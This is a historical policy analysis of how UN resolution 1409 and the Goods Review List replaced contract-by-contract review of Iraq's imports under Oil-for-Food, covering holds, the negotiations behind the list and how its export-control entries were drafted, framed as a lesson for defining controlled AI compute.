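# Resolution 1409 and the Goods Review List: reviewing Iraq's imports by list, and what it suggests for defining controlled compute

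## How Iraq's imports were approved before 2002

In May 2002, as part of its sanctions on Iraq, the United Nations Security Council adopted resolution 1409 and with it the Goods Review List, 302 pages of goods that have both civilian and military uses. Before then, the Council's sanctions committee examined most of Iraq's import contracts one at a time. Afterwards, UN staff could approve civilian goods that were not on the list, and only listed goods went to the committee. Governments that want to control the computing hardware behind artificial intelligence face a related choice between judging each sale separately and listing in advance which products need permission.

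### The embargo and Oil-for-Food

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council adopted resolution 661, which prohibited nearly all trade and financial dealings with Iraq, with exceptions for medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. After a military coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council kept the embargo in place through resolution 687 of April 1991 and tied its end to Iraq's disarmament. Paragraph 24 of that resolution separately banned the supply of conventional weapons, military equipment, and anything for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or for missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council later loosened the trade embargo for civilian goods but kept the arms ban, so every purchase presented as civilian raised the question of whether the goods were really for civilian use.

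In 1991, Iraq turned down two offers to let it sell oil to pay for food and medicine. The UN Security Council made a third offer in resolution 986 of April 1995, and Iraq agreed to terms in May 1996. Under the resulting Oil-for-Food Programme, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into an escrow account that the UN controlled, so the Iraqi government never received the money directly. The UN paid suppliers from the account after inspectors confirmed that the approved goods had reached Iraq.

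The Oil-for-Food Programme grew in both size and scope. At first Iraq could sell $2 billion of oil in each 180-day phase. The Council raised the ceiling to $5.256 billion in February 1998 and abolished it in December 1999, partly to give Iraq a reason to cooperate with new weapons inspections (Congressional Research Service, 2002). From mid-1998 the money could also go to civilian infrastructure and to spare parts for the oil industry. A committee has more to check when it reviews a pump or a lorry than when it reviews flour. The fullest account of the programme comes from the Independent Inquiry Committee, which the UN Secretary-General appointed after allegations of corruption and which was led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank. Its report, *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), put total oil sales at $64.2 billion and counted 24 sectors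 of Iraqi life in the programme by 2003.

### Who could decide what

The sanctions committee was known as the 661 Committee, after the resolution that created it. All fifteen members of the Security Council sat on it. They met in private and decided by consensus, which gave every member a veto. The committee adopted the consensus rule at its second meeting, in August 1990. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, the reason is not clear from the minutes. The Council itself needs nine votes out of fifteen, and only its five permanent members have a veto, which applies to matters of substance.

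The Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP), a UN staff office set up by the Secretary-General in October 1997, ran Oil-for-Food. It registered import applications and checked the paperwork, but it could not approve any by itself until early 2000, when it gained authority under resolution 1284 to approve goods on agreed lists of food, medicine and similar items.

Two other bodies gave technical advice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear matters, and a UN inspection commission dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The commission was UNSCOM until December 1999, when the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC. OIP referred contracts to these bodies where necessary, and their experts assessed whether the goods included weapons-related items. Before 2002 neither body could approve or refuse a contract, and any committee member could stop one whatever the experts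 had concluded.

The experts spent most of this effort on dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods that also have a military or weapons use. Oil companies need detonators and explosive charges to work a well, and armies use both. Some insecticides contain chemicals that are also of interest to weapons chemists. Banning all such goods would cripple a civilian economy, so the usual approach is to allow them but check the buyer or the use. The UN Security Council took this approach in *Resolution 1051* (1996), which set up a system for monitoring sales to Iraq of items relevant to the banned weapons. Exporting states had to notify UNSCOM and the IAEA of such sales, and Iraq had to report its dual-use imports, according to the CIA paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. Inspectors learned from these notifications what had entered Iraq, but the notifications did not themselves prohibit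 anything. The information was useful as long as inspectors were in the country to check the goods.

### A contract for water pumps

An Iraqi ministry that wanted to buy water pumps, for example, had to follow procedures that the committee set in August 1996. The committee's chairman, Tono Eitel, sent them to the Council in *Letter dated 8 August 1996 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (1996).

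The pumps first had to appear on the categorised list of purchases in the distribution plan, which Iraq prepared for each phase and the Secretary-General approved. The ministry then chose a supplier and signed a contract. The supplier took the contract to its own government, whose mission to the UN in New York submitted the application. Some governments screened applications before submitting them. A Swedish official told the Independent Inquiry Committee that applications passed through Sweden's National Board of Trade and a European Union legal office before the mission looked at them.

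In New York, customs experts on the UN staff examined the price and value of the contract, checked that pumps were on the categorised list, and made sure the escrow account held enough money. They reported their findings to the committee, and the application went to its members.

The committee then approved a contract if no member objected by the deadline, which was two business days for food and medicine and seven days for other civilian goods, including pumps. If the committee found fault with a food or medicine contract, the supplier could still ship the goods but could not be paid from the escrow account. A supplier could not ship pumps to Iraq without the committee's approval.

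A member that objected to a contract could block it, which amounted to a refusal, or put it on hold, usually while waiting for more information. Under the terms in the United Nations' *Iraq Sanctions Committee Approves 'Points of Understanding'* (1997), a blocked contract lost its allocated funds at once, while a contract on hold kept them until five working days after the deadline for objections. If the member later lifted the hold, the contract went to the front of the queue. The grace period suggests that the committee expected holds to be short. But the rules for civilian goods set no deadline for resolving objections, and by July 2001 the British government was sorting held applications by how many months they had waited.

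A hold also stopped everything in the contract. If one motor in the order raised a question, the pumps and pipes were delayed too, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), the auditor of the US Congress.

Some of the fifteen members reviewed contracts more closely than others. Jean-David Levitte, a former French ambassador to the UN, later wrote that only the United States and Britain received the complete contracts, because they had asked for them. According to GAO, the United States, Britain and Norway reviewed every contract. The American review was by far the most extensive. The US mission sent each application to Washington, where about 60 officials in the State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies assessed the military potential of each item and checked the end user's record with similar goods. If they wanted to know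 more about an item, the United States often wrote to the supplier, usually through the mission of the supplier's country, and the contract stayed on hold until a satisfactory answer arrived.

If nobody objected, or the objection was withdrawn, the bank that held the escrow account issued a letter of credit. Once UN-appointed inspectors confirmed that the pumps had arrived at the Iraqi border, the supplier got its money.

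### The growth of holds

Committee members were arguing about holds as early as July 1997. The sums on hold grew quickly after the Council lifted the ceiling on oil sales at the end of 1999. No single series of figures covers the whole period. Benon Sevan, OIP's executive director, gave totals in United Nations statements, and Peter Hain, a British foreign office minister, gave others to Parliament, recorded in Hansard (2000) and Hansard (2001). The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, a British group, circulated OIP's weekly figures on its mailing list, and UN News' *Iraq* published later ones. The last count comes from the committee's annual report, which its new chairman, Gunter Pleuger, submitted in *Letter dated 6 March 2003 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (2003).

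| Date | Contracts on hold | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2000 | 1,180 | $1.73 billion | United Nations |
| Early November 2000 | not given | about $2.2 billion | Hansard |
| Early February 2001 | not given | $3.18 billion | Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq |
| Mid-May 2001 | not given | about $3.7 billion | UN News |
| 6 July 2001 | 1,350 | not given | Hansard |
| February 2002 | not given | $5.32 billion | United Nations |
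| April 2002 | more than 2,100 | $5.1 billion | GAO |
| Late June 2002 | 2,202 | over $5.4 billion | Pleuger |

The value on hold tripled in under two years, partly because the programme had grown and there were more contracts to hold. But the share on hold also rose, from 10.6 per cent of the contracts sent to the committee in July 2000 to 16.6 per cent in February 2001, so members had become stricter, the goods had become harder to judge, or both.

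The share of applications on hold was larger by value than by number. Hain told Parliament that "only" 1,350 of some 19,700 applications were on hold, or 7 per cent. By value the share was nearly double that, with about $3.7 billion on hold in May against the $28.7 billion of applications that the UN had received by early July. Holds fell more heavily on large contracts. One electricity contract worth $147 million accounted for most of the rise in holds during one week in May 2001.

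The United States placed roughly nine in ten holds and Britain nearly all the rest. Officials from the Netherlands, Norway and Syria told the Independent Inquiry Committee that their countries had never placed a hold.

UN News gives missing technical specifications and possible dual use as the common reasons for holding contracts, and Hain likewise attributed most holds to applications with too little information. GAO lists some of the contracts awaiting approval in spring 2002. One was for $34 million of water supply trucks, held until the supplier gave more details of their composition and how much weight they could bear, presumably because a strong enough truck can carry military loads. Another combined equipment for making agricultural tyres with insecticides that included controlled chemicals. The United States also held contracts when it suspected that an Iraqi front company was involved,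 or when it wanted more time to review long documents.

In practice, holds served as a weapons control and did little against corruption. OIP told the sanctions committee about contracts that looked overpriced, which could be a sign of kickbacks to the Iraqi government. The Independent Inquiry Committee appears to have found only one case in which a member of the sanctions committee put such a contract on hold because of its price.

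### The dispute over holds

The best argument for holds was the absence of weapons inspectors. The UN withdrew them in December 1998 after repeated Iraqi obstruction, and they had not returned by spring 2002. The UN still had 158 observers in Iraq, but they were not weapons inspectors and did not follow every item to its final use. At the border, 78 contract staff looked at about 7 to 10 per cent of approved deliveries and relied on shipping documents for the rest. Misuse of a pump, for example, was unlikely to be caught after delivery, so a cautious government had good reason to ask questions beforehand. The worry about diversion was also reasonable. Iraqi officials told the Independent Inquiry Committee that civilian ministries had often bought goods, especially trucks, for the Ministry of Defence, the intelligence services and other bodies that had no right to use the programme.

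But holds could only affect trade that went through the programme. GAO estimated that Iraq had earned $6.6 billion outside UN control between 1997 and 2001, mainly from smuggled oil. The border staff had no authority to stop goods that Iraq bought with that money. French officials thought holds encouraged smuggling.

Critics of the holds argued that they hindered repairs. In April 2000 Sevan complained in a United Nations statement about the large number of holds on electricity, water and sanitation, transport and telecommunications, which affected every other sector. Holds on oil equipment were a further problem because oil paid for the whole programme. That September he offered to have UN staff monitor particular items if the committee wished, but added, "To do that, we first need the supplies to be in Iraq." By January 2002 he was writing to the committee's chairman of his "grave concern",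 according to a UN report relayed by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq.

Sevan is a compromised witness, because the Independent Inquiry Committee concluded that he had secretly solicited Iraqi oil allocations for a small trading company and made nearly $150,000 from them. But the Secretary-General had made the same complaint about holds, so it doesn't depend on Sevan's credibility.

It is harder to say how much faster Iraq would have recovered without the holds, because some of the stalled projects would have been delayed for other reasons. Hain claimed in Hansard that Iraq's own bureaucracy was delaying $1.1 billion of goods that the committee had already approved. According to a United Nations statement, Sevan's office calculated in February 2002 that if members lifted every hold at once, the programme would be $6.9 billion short of what it needed.

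Other delegations disagreed about American motives. One Dutch official suspected that the holds served a policy of regime change. A Portuguese official called the American and British approach restrictive but saw no malice in it, since only those two countries had the staff to screen the contracts. A US official conceded to the Independent Inquiry Committee that the United States interpreted dual use more broadly than other members did, and defended this as a way to protect the sanctions. Except for the weapons-related items that states had to report under resolution 1051, the sanctions committee had no agreed text for deciding whether a particular pump or truck was suspect. Because the committee worked by consensus, the broadest definition held by any member prevailed.

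## Choosing a list in place of approval for every contract

The Security Council could require its committee's approval for every contract, exempt named safe goods and review the rest, or review only named sensitive goods and approve the rest. By early 2001 it had tried the first two approaches, and the Goods Review List was the third.

### Three ways to review imports

A committee that reviews every contract doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. Members can consider the buyer, quantity and destination together, and can respond to new products. The drawback is open-ended suspicion, which had produced so many holds. Gordon's *Cool War*, an attack on the sanctions that draws on confidential UN documents, describes how the United States blocked water tankers because Iraq might use them to carry chemical weapons. UNMOVIC's experts had no objection, since tankers with their type of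 lining were not on the 1051 lists of notifiable items. In September 2001, disagreements of this kind affected nearly 200 humanitarian contracts.

The exempt lists under paragraph 17 of resolution 1284 covered food, medical goods, and basic agricultural and educational supplies. They brought quick relief where the need was most urgent, with little risk, because goods skipped the committee only if its members had already agreed that they were harmless. Goods just outside the lists could still be delayed. Most food contracts soon bypassed the committee, but when a Syrian company applied in 2000 to mill flour for Iraq, its contract went to the members. Gordon reports that Russia, China, France and Argentina supported it. The American delegate replied that "there should be no hurry", the British delegate had questions about transport and insurance, and the project went no further.

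Reviewing only named sensitive goods helps suppliers, who can look up a product before they sign a contract. Governments also need to argue about each category of goods only once, when they write the list, and their experts can then concentrate on the goods that worry them. But somebody has to identify the dangerous goods in advance.

The methods differ most in who pays when a product comes along that nobody thought of:

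| Method | Harmless product nobody thought of | Dangerous product nobody thought of |
|---|---|---|
| Committee approves every contract | The buyer waits until every member is satisfied | A member may notice it and stop the sale |
| Safe goods exempt, the rest reviewed | The buyer waits, because the product is not on the safe list | A member may notice it and stop the sale |
| Sensitive goods reviewed, the rest approved | The buyer gets it without committee review | Iraq gets it, and the people its weapons threaten bear the risk |

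A government that dislikes the risk in the bottom row can ask for a longer list, but each extra entry makes some harmless goods wait for approval again. Much of the bargaining over the Goods Review List was about its length.

### The "smart sanctions" proposal

The two governments that placed nearly all the holds proposed the change in method. Support for the sanctions was already weakening when George W. Bush became US president in January 2001. In March 2000, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had told the Council that the UN was in danger of losing "the argument or propaganda war" over who was to blame for Iraqi suffering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Under Pressure, U.S. Agrees to Lift Some Curbs on Iraq*. The Congressional Research Service (2002) noted that some countries in the region had relaxed their enforcement or were openly defying the sanctions.

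*UN Security Council Overhauls Iraqi Sanctions Regime* (Wagner 2002) gives two reasons for the change. The new administration thought the sanctions were ineffective, and it wanted to answer the charge that the sanctions, rather than Saddam Hussein's policies, were causing hardship in Iraq. Gordon also cites the embarrassment over US holds on $280 million of medical supplies, including vaccines for children. The United States had argued that Iraq might use live cultures in the vaccines to grow weapons, but it lifted the holds in March 2001 after the press reported them.

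In May 2001 Britain and the United States proposed what American officials called "smart sanctions". Their draft resolution would have lifted the embargo on ordinary civilian goods and introduced a review list for dual-use goods. It would also have tightened restrictions on the companies that bought Iraqi oil and designated the border crossings that goods could use, to stop Iraq from smuggling oil out and spending the money on weapons. The two governments thought these measures belonged together because neither a list nor holds could stop purchases made with smuggled oil money.

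The Oil-for-Food Programme was due for renewal at the start of June, before members had agreed on the draft. In resolution 1352 of 1 June, the Council extended the programme for 30 days instead of the usual six months. The Council also said it intended to agree on changes to the sanctions, according to UN News' *Security Council holds open debate on oil-for-food programme for Iraq*.

Russia then became the main obstacle. Its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, that the plan was "a major threat to Russian trade and economic interests", according to the Jamestown Foundation. Iraq chose its own suppliers and used contracts to reward its friends, so Russia risked losing business if it backed the plan, even though freer civilian trade should have helped its exporters. France had been Iraq's biggest trading partner under the programme until it opposed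 Iraq's illegal surcharges on oil and helped to train UN inspectors. Iraq then cut its trade with France nearly in half, as Lynch (2001) reported in the Washington Post article *Iraq Uses Its Buying Power As Leverage*. Russia had more to lose, because Iraq also owed it about $7 billion for arms bought in the 1980s.

Russia also made a political argument against the British draft. Sergey Lavrov, its ambassador to the UN, argued in an open Council debate on 26 June that the draft would end hopes of renewed arms monitoring. Russia's own draft would have suspended the sanctions indefinitely once Iraq let inspectors return. McMahon (2001), reporting for RFE/RL, expected that draft to fail as well. Britain and the United States wanted restrictions they could defend for years, while Russia wanted a way to end the sanctions.

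China and France had fewer objections to a list. Both had criticised the holds. At a committee meeting in April 2000, the French delegate complained that a contract for intensive-care ventilators had stayed on hold for more than five months, although France had answered the technical questions promptly. On 29 June 2001 the United States and China announced that they had agreed with Britain and France on the list of dual-use goods. Russia still threatened to veto the resolution, and the United States and Britain shelved it. On 3 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1360, which extended the programme for another 150 days and left the committee's review of contracts unchanged.

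### A draft list with a six-month delay

By the next renewal, in November 2001, relations between Russia and the United States had improved after the attacks of 11 September. The United States and Britain had also apparently given up on the measures against smuggling, because Iraq's neighbours profited from the trade and opposed them, so only the list remained.

The Council adopted resolution 1382 on 29 November in a three-minute meeting. In paragraph 2, as printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme for Six Months* (2001), the Council noted a proposed Goods Review List, attached as an annex, and decided that it "will adopt" the list for use from 30 May 2002, subject to any refinements that members agreed in the meantime. The annex in the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2001) is dated 29 June 2001, so the Council started from the list that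 the other four permanent members had settled that summer.

Russia gained six months to negotiate, and Lavrov said, "We are satisfied," but Russia had also accepted a deadline. As paragraph 2 was worded, the Council had already decided to adopt the June list if the talks produced no changes, so Russia now had to negotiate any refinements it wanted.

In those talks Russia argued that the list was far too long. It wanted more civilian goods taken off, especially equipment for rebuilding Iraq's infrastructure, which Russian companies hoped to supply. The negotiators reached an outline agreement in Moscow on 28 March 2002. Baker (2002) reports in *US and Russia* that they still disagreed over whether the UN should monitor cargo and dump trucks, as the Americans wanted. The Americans cited evidence that Iraq had turned such trucks into military vehicles.

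The possibility of war may have influenced Russia. Alexander Pikayev, an analyst at the Carnegie Moscow Center, thought Moscow was making concessions on sanctions hoping to delay or avert an American attack. Dmitri Trenin, another Moscow analyst, thought Russian leaders knew they could not prevent an attack and wanted any new government in Baghdad to honour Iraq's obligations to Russia. Russia did not get a very different list, and Wagner calls the revisions of those months "minor".

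### Contracts released during the talks

Russia got its contracts released. The United States lifted holds at several important points in the negotiations, and some diplomats concluded that it was buying support. The evidence for this is stronger for some releases than for others.

On 1 June 2001, hours after Russia dropped its objection to resolution 1352, the United States announced that it would lift holds on nearly $800 million of contracts. UN News counted 410 applications worth $703.5 million, for goods ranging from school supplies to oil equipment. James Cunningham, an American ambassador at the UN, denied that this was in exchange for Russia's vote. According to the Irish Times' *UN extends Iraqi oil-for-food plan*, he said officials had been re-examining the holds in light of the system they were proposing. Companies from Russia, China, France and Tunisia, all Council members, accounted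 for only about a quarter of the contracts' value, which gives his account some support.

The release of Chinese contracts looks more like a trade. In the last week of June 2001, the United States lifted holds on about $80 million of Chinese contracts, most of them the day before the two countries announced their agreement on the list. Lynch (2001), in *Trade Deal Won Chinese Support*, identified the contracts from internal UN records. The largest was a $28 million sale of mobile telephone equipment by Huawei, which the Pentagon had accused of helping Iraq upgrade its anti-aircraft batteries. Another was a $34,000 sale of cable that the United States had blocked because it might be used in chemical or biological weapons.

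China's deputy ambassador told reporters that Washington had "promised to take care of some of our concerns". A senior American official said, "There wasn't a quid pro quo", and others said technical experts had assessed the Huawei contract before its release. But officials acknowledged easing the holds to help win broad support for the new system.

The United States linked the release of contracts to Russian support almost explicitly. Lynch's *Russia is Top Iraqi Importer* (2002) reported that the administration had pledged in December 2001 to release more than $200 million of Russian contracts while it sought Moscow's support. On 9 January it released a power-station company's contract worth $147 million, which may have been the electricity contract for the same sum that had pushed up the total on hold in May 2001. Washington also made clear that further Russian contracts would move faster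 if Moscow endorsed the list. By the end of the March talks it had agreed to unblock more than $700 million of the $860 million in Russian contracts on hold, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Sanctions Proposal on Iraq Gets a Boost*. Gordon quotes a diplomat in the Financial Times who called this the boldest American attempt yet "to use the holds to buy political agreement".

Gordon goes further, alleging that the United States punished Russia in July 2001 by putting nearly all of Russia's contracts with Iraq on hold. This claim is less certain, because Gordon also writes in the same passage that Russia vetoed the British draft, when it only threatened to. In January 2002, the Russian deals on hold were worth about $900 million, out of more than $4 billion that Russian companies had signed since 1996.

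So the charge that the United States traded holds for support is well founded for Russia, plausible for China and weak for the big release of June 2001. The released goods were not necessarily dangerous, since many might have passed without committee review under the new list anyway, as Cunningham roughly argued. But if so, the United States had been holding goods that its own proposal would treat as harmless.

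Iraq was also using contracts to bargain. Syria had just resisted American appeals to put its imports of Iraqi oil under UN control, and its trade with Iraq rose from $300 million in the first half of 2001 to $922 million in the second. A Council diplomat told Lynch that the Americans would reward Russia for accepting the list and the Iraqis would probably punish it.

### The vote of 14 May 2002

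Syria, the only Arab member of the Council, delayed the vote while its ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, consulted his government. Council experts had rejected a series of Syrian amendments, including one that mentioned a country's right to defend itself if attacked. CBS News' *U.N. Overhauls Iraq Sanctions* connects this amendment to American threats against Saddam Hussein.

The Council then adopted resolution 1409 by 15 votes to none. Russia and China co-sponsored it with the United States, Britain, France, Norway and Bulgaria. Wehbe disliked the text, but the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002) records him explaining that Syria voted for it to preserve the Council's unity and avoid further damage to its credibility. He had hoped for an end to politically motivated blocking of contracts, and he feared that the new procedures would raise exporters'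 costs, which Iraqis would end up paying. He also accused the Council of double standards over Israel.

The United States favored the change partly because it would deprive Iraq of an excuse. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state who had led the Moscow talks, argued that it would make it clearer that Iraq's government was responsible for the condition of its people. David Cortright, who had helped write a review of the sanctions, made much the same point to RFE/RL (2002). Lavrov accepted that humanitarian goods would move more easily but maintained that Iraq could rebuild its economy only if the Council lifted the sanctions.

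Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed al-Douri, complained that the list still included computers, crop-sprayers and cosmetics and "will prevent any development of the Iraqi economy", according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002). Iraq accepted the new arrangement two days after the vote. It had little choice, because the programme supplied at least 80 per cent of its revenue, by Council diplomats' estimate.

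### What resolution 1409 changed

The resolution's main changes are in four short paragraphs. In paragraph 2, the Council adopted the revised list and the procedures for applying it from 30 May 2002. In paragraph 3, it authorised states to permit the sale to Iraq of any goods except military goods and any listed items the sanctions committee had not approved. This widened the range of goods Iraq could buy and sped up the review. According to Wagner, Iraq could previously import food and certain infrastructure, health and agricultural goods, but the rules effectively kept out most other civilian products.

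Paragraph 4 allowed money in the UN escrow account to pay for everything that paragraph 3 permitted, on the existing conditions, which included a distribution plan. In paragraph 5 the Council committed itself to reviewing the list regularly, with the first review within 180 days. These reviews let it add dangerous products that nobody had thought of, though only for future sales. The Council first changed the list in December 2002.

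The embargo stayed in force. Wagner writes that the resolution "effectively lifts" it for civilian trade, which fairly describes what Iraq could now buy but not the law. Paragraph 3 made an exception to the trade ban in resolution 661 only for sales that followed the UN procedures. A company that sold ordinary tractors to Iraq without an application would still have broken the embargo. Iraq's oil money continued to go into the escrow account.

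The arms ban also stayed in place, separate from the list. If UN experts found military goods in an application, they had to treat it as ineligible, and the committee had no power to approve it. The committee could approve any item on the Goods Review List, although Baker describes the list as "a list of banned products".

The Council also kept parts of the two older methods. The new procedures replaced resolution 1284's rules for processing exempt goods, but they let UNMOVIC and the IAEA, with the committee's consent, identify categories of goods that contained nothing on the list. OIP could then approve those categories by itself. The committee still decided on listed items by consensus, so a single member could keep a listed computer or truck out of Iraq.

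## Writing the list from existing export-control lists

The drafters took most of the Goods Review List from lists that UN inspectors and export-licensing offices were already using, then added a short set of items with Iraq in mind. In *Letter dated 3 May 2002 from the Deputy Permanent Representative*, Cunningham (2002) asked the president of the Security Council to circulate the list, which became UN document S/2002/515. The Council voted eleven days later.

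### Where the pages came from

The annex to resolution 1382, published in November 2001, has three parts: goods that exporters already had to report under resolution 1051, the contents of UN document S/2001/1120, and fourteen individual items. By May 2002 the drafters had sorted all of this into five sections.

| Section | Subject | Pages | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chemical | 2–19 | 1051 lists |
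| B | Biological | 20–28 | 1051 lists |
| C | Missile | 29–52 | 1051 lists |
| D | Nuclear | 53–142 | 1051 lists |
| E | Conventional | 143–302 | S/2001/1120 and most of the individual items |

The drafters seem to have carried over the 1051 lists with little editing. In Section A, dual-use chemicals are still "subject to notification" under resolution 1051, and in Section C missile-related goods are still "notifiable". In 1996 an exporter of a listed product had to send a notice, but in 2002 the same words meant that the product needed the sanctions committee's permission.

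The old text also included some outright bans. Section A has a second list, of chemicals that Iraq normally could not buy at all, and Section C opens with prohibited missile systems. Section C also requires review of some valves above one threshold and prohibits them above a higher one. So a supplier who found a product in the Goods Review List could not assume that the committee was free to approve it.

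According to the United Nations' *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq*, the definitions in the 1051 lists themselves came partly from the inspectors' monitoring plans, as revised in 1995, and partly from definitions already used in international trade. The trade definitions probably came from three groups of supplier states that agree on what their members should control: the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime for missiles, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group for nuclear goods. The handbook's compendium of terms does not name any of these groups, so the link is inferred from the overlap in subject matter.

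The Australia Group at least had a connection with Iraq from the beginning. According to SIPRI's *Controls on international transfers*, states formed it in 1985 out of concern about the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war. Other parts of the 1051 lists were specific to Iraq. The missile section, for example, starts from the 150-kilometre range the Council had set in resolution 687.

Section E's origin is much easier to establish. S/2001/1120 came from the US mission to the UN and contained 149 pages of entries based on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common export controls for conventional arms and dual-use goods. The Council did not mention Wassenaar in the annex to resolution 1382, but the Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2000) has the same nine categories as Section E, from advanced materials to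 propulsion, and the same numbering system.

The opening entries of Section E match the Wassenaar text almost word for word, with "does not control" changed to "does not require review of". The drafters missed at least one use of the old wording, in an entry for plastics made from materials "controlled by" another entry. They also changed "a controlled environment" to "an controlled environment", which looks like a search-and-replace error.

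The drafters must have worked from the Wassenaar list as amended on 1 December 2000, or from a later edition. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of the changes made to the List of Dual-Use Goods* (2000) records that on that date members added an entry for fly-cutting machines, which cut very smooth surfaces, and put silicon carbide on a list of chip materials. Both additions are in Section E. Members also deleted a paragraph on telecommunications software without renumbering the ones after it, and Section E has the words "Not used" in its place.

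Section E gave the committee its first agreed text for goods that might help Iraq's conventional forces, such as trucks or telephone exchanges. It also lengthened the list from 141 pages to about 300.

### How an entry works

An official should be able to tell from a product's data sheet whether an entry covers it. The main pump entry in Section A, for example, covers pumps that resist corrosion, have one of several designs that limit leaks (such as a diaphragm or a magnetic drive), and have a maximum flow of at least 0.01 cubic metres (10 litres) a minute, roughly what a kitchen tap delivers. The entry uses the maximum flow that the manufacturer specifies at a standard temperature and pressure, so nobody has to run the pump to classify it.

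"Corrosion resistant" here means that every surface touching the chemicals is made of a material from one of eleven groups, which include glass, titanium, silver, fluoropolymers such as Teflon, and alloys with more than 40 per cent nickel. Ordinary cast-iron pumps of any power, which the ministry in the earlier example could have bought for a water main, would therefore not have met this entry. A much smaller diaphragm pump with Teflon surfaces, which a waterworks might need for its treatment chemicals, could well have met it.

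Similarly, a corrosion-resistant valve is listed if its smallest inner diameter is 12.5 millimetres or more. For both pumps and valves, whether an item is listed depends mostly on its material, and the size limit mainly exempts small laboratory equipment. Neither entry sets a condition on the buyer or the quantity, so one pump for a hospital and two hundred for a chemical plant have the same status.

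Many entries also have exclusion notes, which exempt goods that would otherwise meet the description. An entry for instruments that detect chemicals in the air excludes household smoke detectors. In Section E, computer-controllable lathes need review if they can position a part to within 4.5 micrometres and can coordinate movement along two or more axes, but lathes specially designed for making contact lenses are exempt. An entry for advanced composite materials excludes finished sporting goods. Such notes could let negotiators keep a strict threshold while exempting a civilian trade they knew about.

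A threshold also needs a method of measurement. For machine tools, Section E refers to an international standard and lets a builder state one accuracy figure for a whole model instead of testing every machine. The builder gets this figure by measuring five machines and averaging the results for each axis. If a milling machine or lathe falls just outside the limit, with a stated accuracy of 6.5 micrometres or better, the builder should confirm the figure every eighteen months. Otherwise, a builder could improve a model past the threshold and keep selling it under the old figure.

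Section E also has 23 pages of definitions. A term has its defined meaning only where it appears in quotation marks, and otherwise it has its dictionary meaning. The computer entry, for instance, depends on the defined term "digital computer".

Each entry in Section E has a code that shows its place in the list. In 3.A.2.c.1, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment, the 2 for general-purpose electronic equipment, the c for signal analysers and the 1 for one range of frequencies. In place of the A, other entries have B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software or E for technology, which here means the specific information needed to develop, make or use a product.

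Software and technology have their own letters because a buyer who cannot get a machine may try to get the drawings. Section A likewise requires review of blueprints for manufacturing a listed pump, but not of the minimum information for using one or anything already public. Section E goes further in one respect, because information required to make a listed lathe needs review even if the buyer intends to use it for an unlisted one.

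Three general notes apply across Section E, and the drafters loosened the borrowed versions in some respects and tightened them in others. They added an exemption for equipment specially designed for medical use, which escapes review even if it contains parts listed in Section E, unless the supplier states a non-medical use. They kept the exemption for software sold over the counter or by mail order, although encryption software has its own rules.

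But they left out a sentence in the Wassenaar Arrangement list that exempts public technology and basic scientific research. Read literally, Section E could therefore require review of information that anyone could find in a library. The omission may have been an oversight, because the definitions still include "basic scientific research" and mark it as a term from the technology note, where it no longer appears. The chemical section kept the equivalent exemption.

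### What the drafters added for Iraq

The fourteen individual items came under headings such as "Sensors, Electronic Warfare, and Night Vision" and "Heavy Military Transport". Many of them lowered a threshold that Wassenaar members had set for exports in general. The drafters then merged most of the items into Section E, so an addition often appears next to the entry it extends.

| Goods | Borrowed entry | Addition for Iraq | Result in May 2002 |
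|---|---|---|---|
| Signal analysers | Above 31 GHz | 4 to 31 GHz | 4 GHz and above |
| Network analysers | Above 40 GHz | 4 to 40 GHz | 4 GHz and above |
| Towed arrays of underwater microphones | Deeper than 35 metres | 15 to 35 metres | Deeper than 15 metres |
| Chip-making equipment | Lithography at 0.5 micrometres or finer | Most kinds of equipment at 1.0 micrometre | Both entries |
| Encryption equipment | Keys above a set length | Any key length | Any key length |

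A signal analyser displays the strength of a signal at different frequencies, and engineers use one to test radars as well as telephone networks. The borrowed entry covered only analysers that could work above 31 gigahertz. The Iraq entry covers the range from 4 to 31 gigahertz.

The addition shifted the numbering, so one type of analyser has the code 3.A.2.c.2 in the Wassenaar list but 3.A.2.c.3 in Section E. An official who relied on Wassenaar codes from memory could therefore look up the wrong entry. The drafters made a similar mistake in the exclusion notes under entry 1.C.14, which still refer to 1.C.12, presumably the entry's number before they inserted others ahead of it.

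The analysers also appear to have lost an exemption. In the annex to resolution 1382, analysers and several related instruments were exempt from review if they were part of a civil telecommunications project and the supplier's government certified the civil use. The May 2002 entries for signal and network analysers include no such exemption. A telephone company that needed an analyser to maintain its network would have had to wait for the committee.

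The Iraq list also broadened the controls on optical fibre cable. The borrowed text had exempted standard civil telecommunications cables, but the entry that replaced it dropped the exemption and covers all optical fibre cables more than 5 metres long. Five metres of cable can connect equipment within a room but not two buildings, so almost any fibre for a telephone network became a listed item. The Pentagon's accusation against Huawei partly explains the concern about telecommunications, but the entry applies equally to civilian uses, such as a cable between two hospitals.

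The drafters removed the minimum key length from the encryption entry, so it covers equipment that uses either of the two main kinds of encryption algorithm with a key of any length. A technical note above the entry still gives a rule for counting key length. The drafters kept the exclusions for retail products, banking equipment and ordinary mobile phones.

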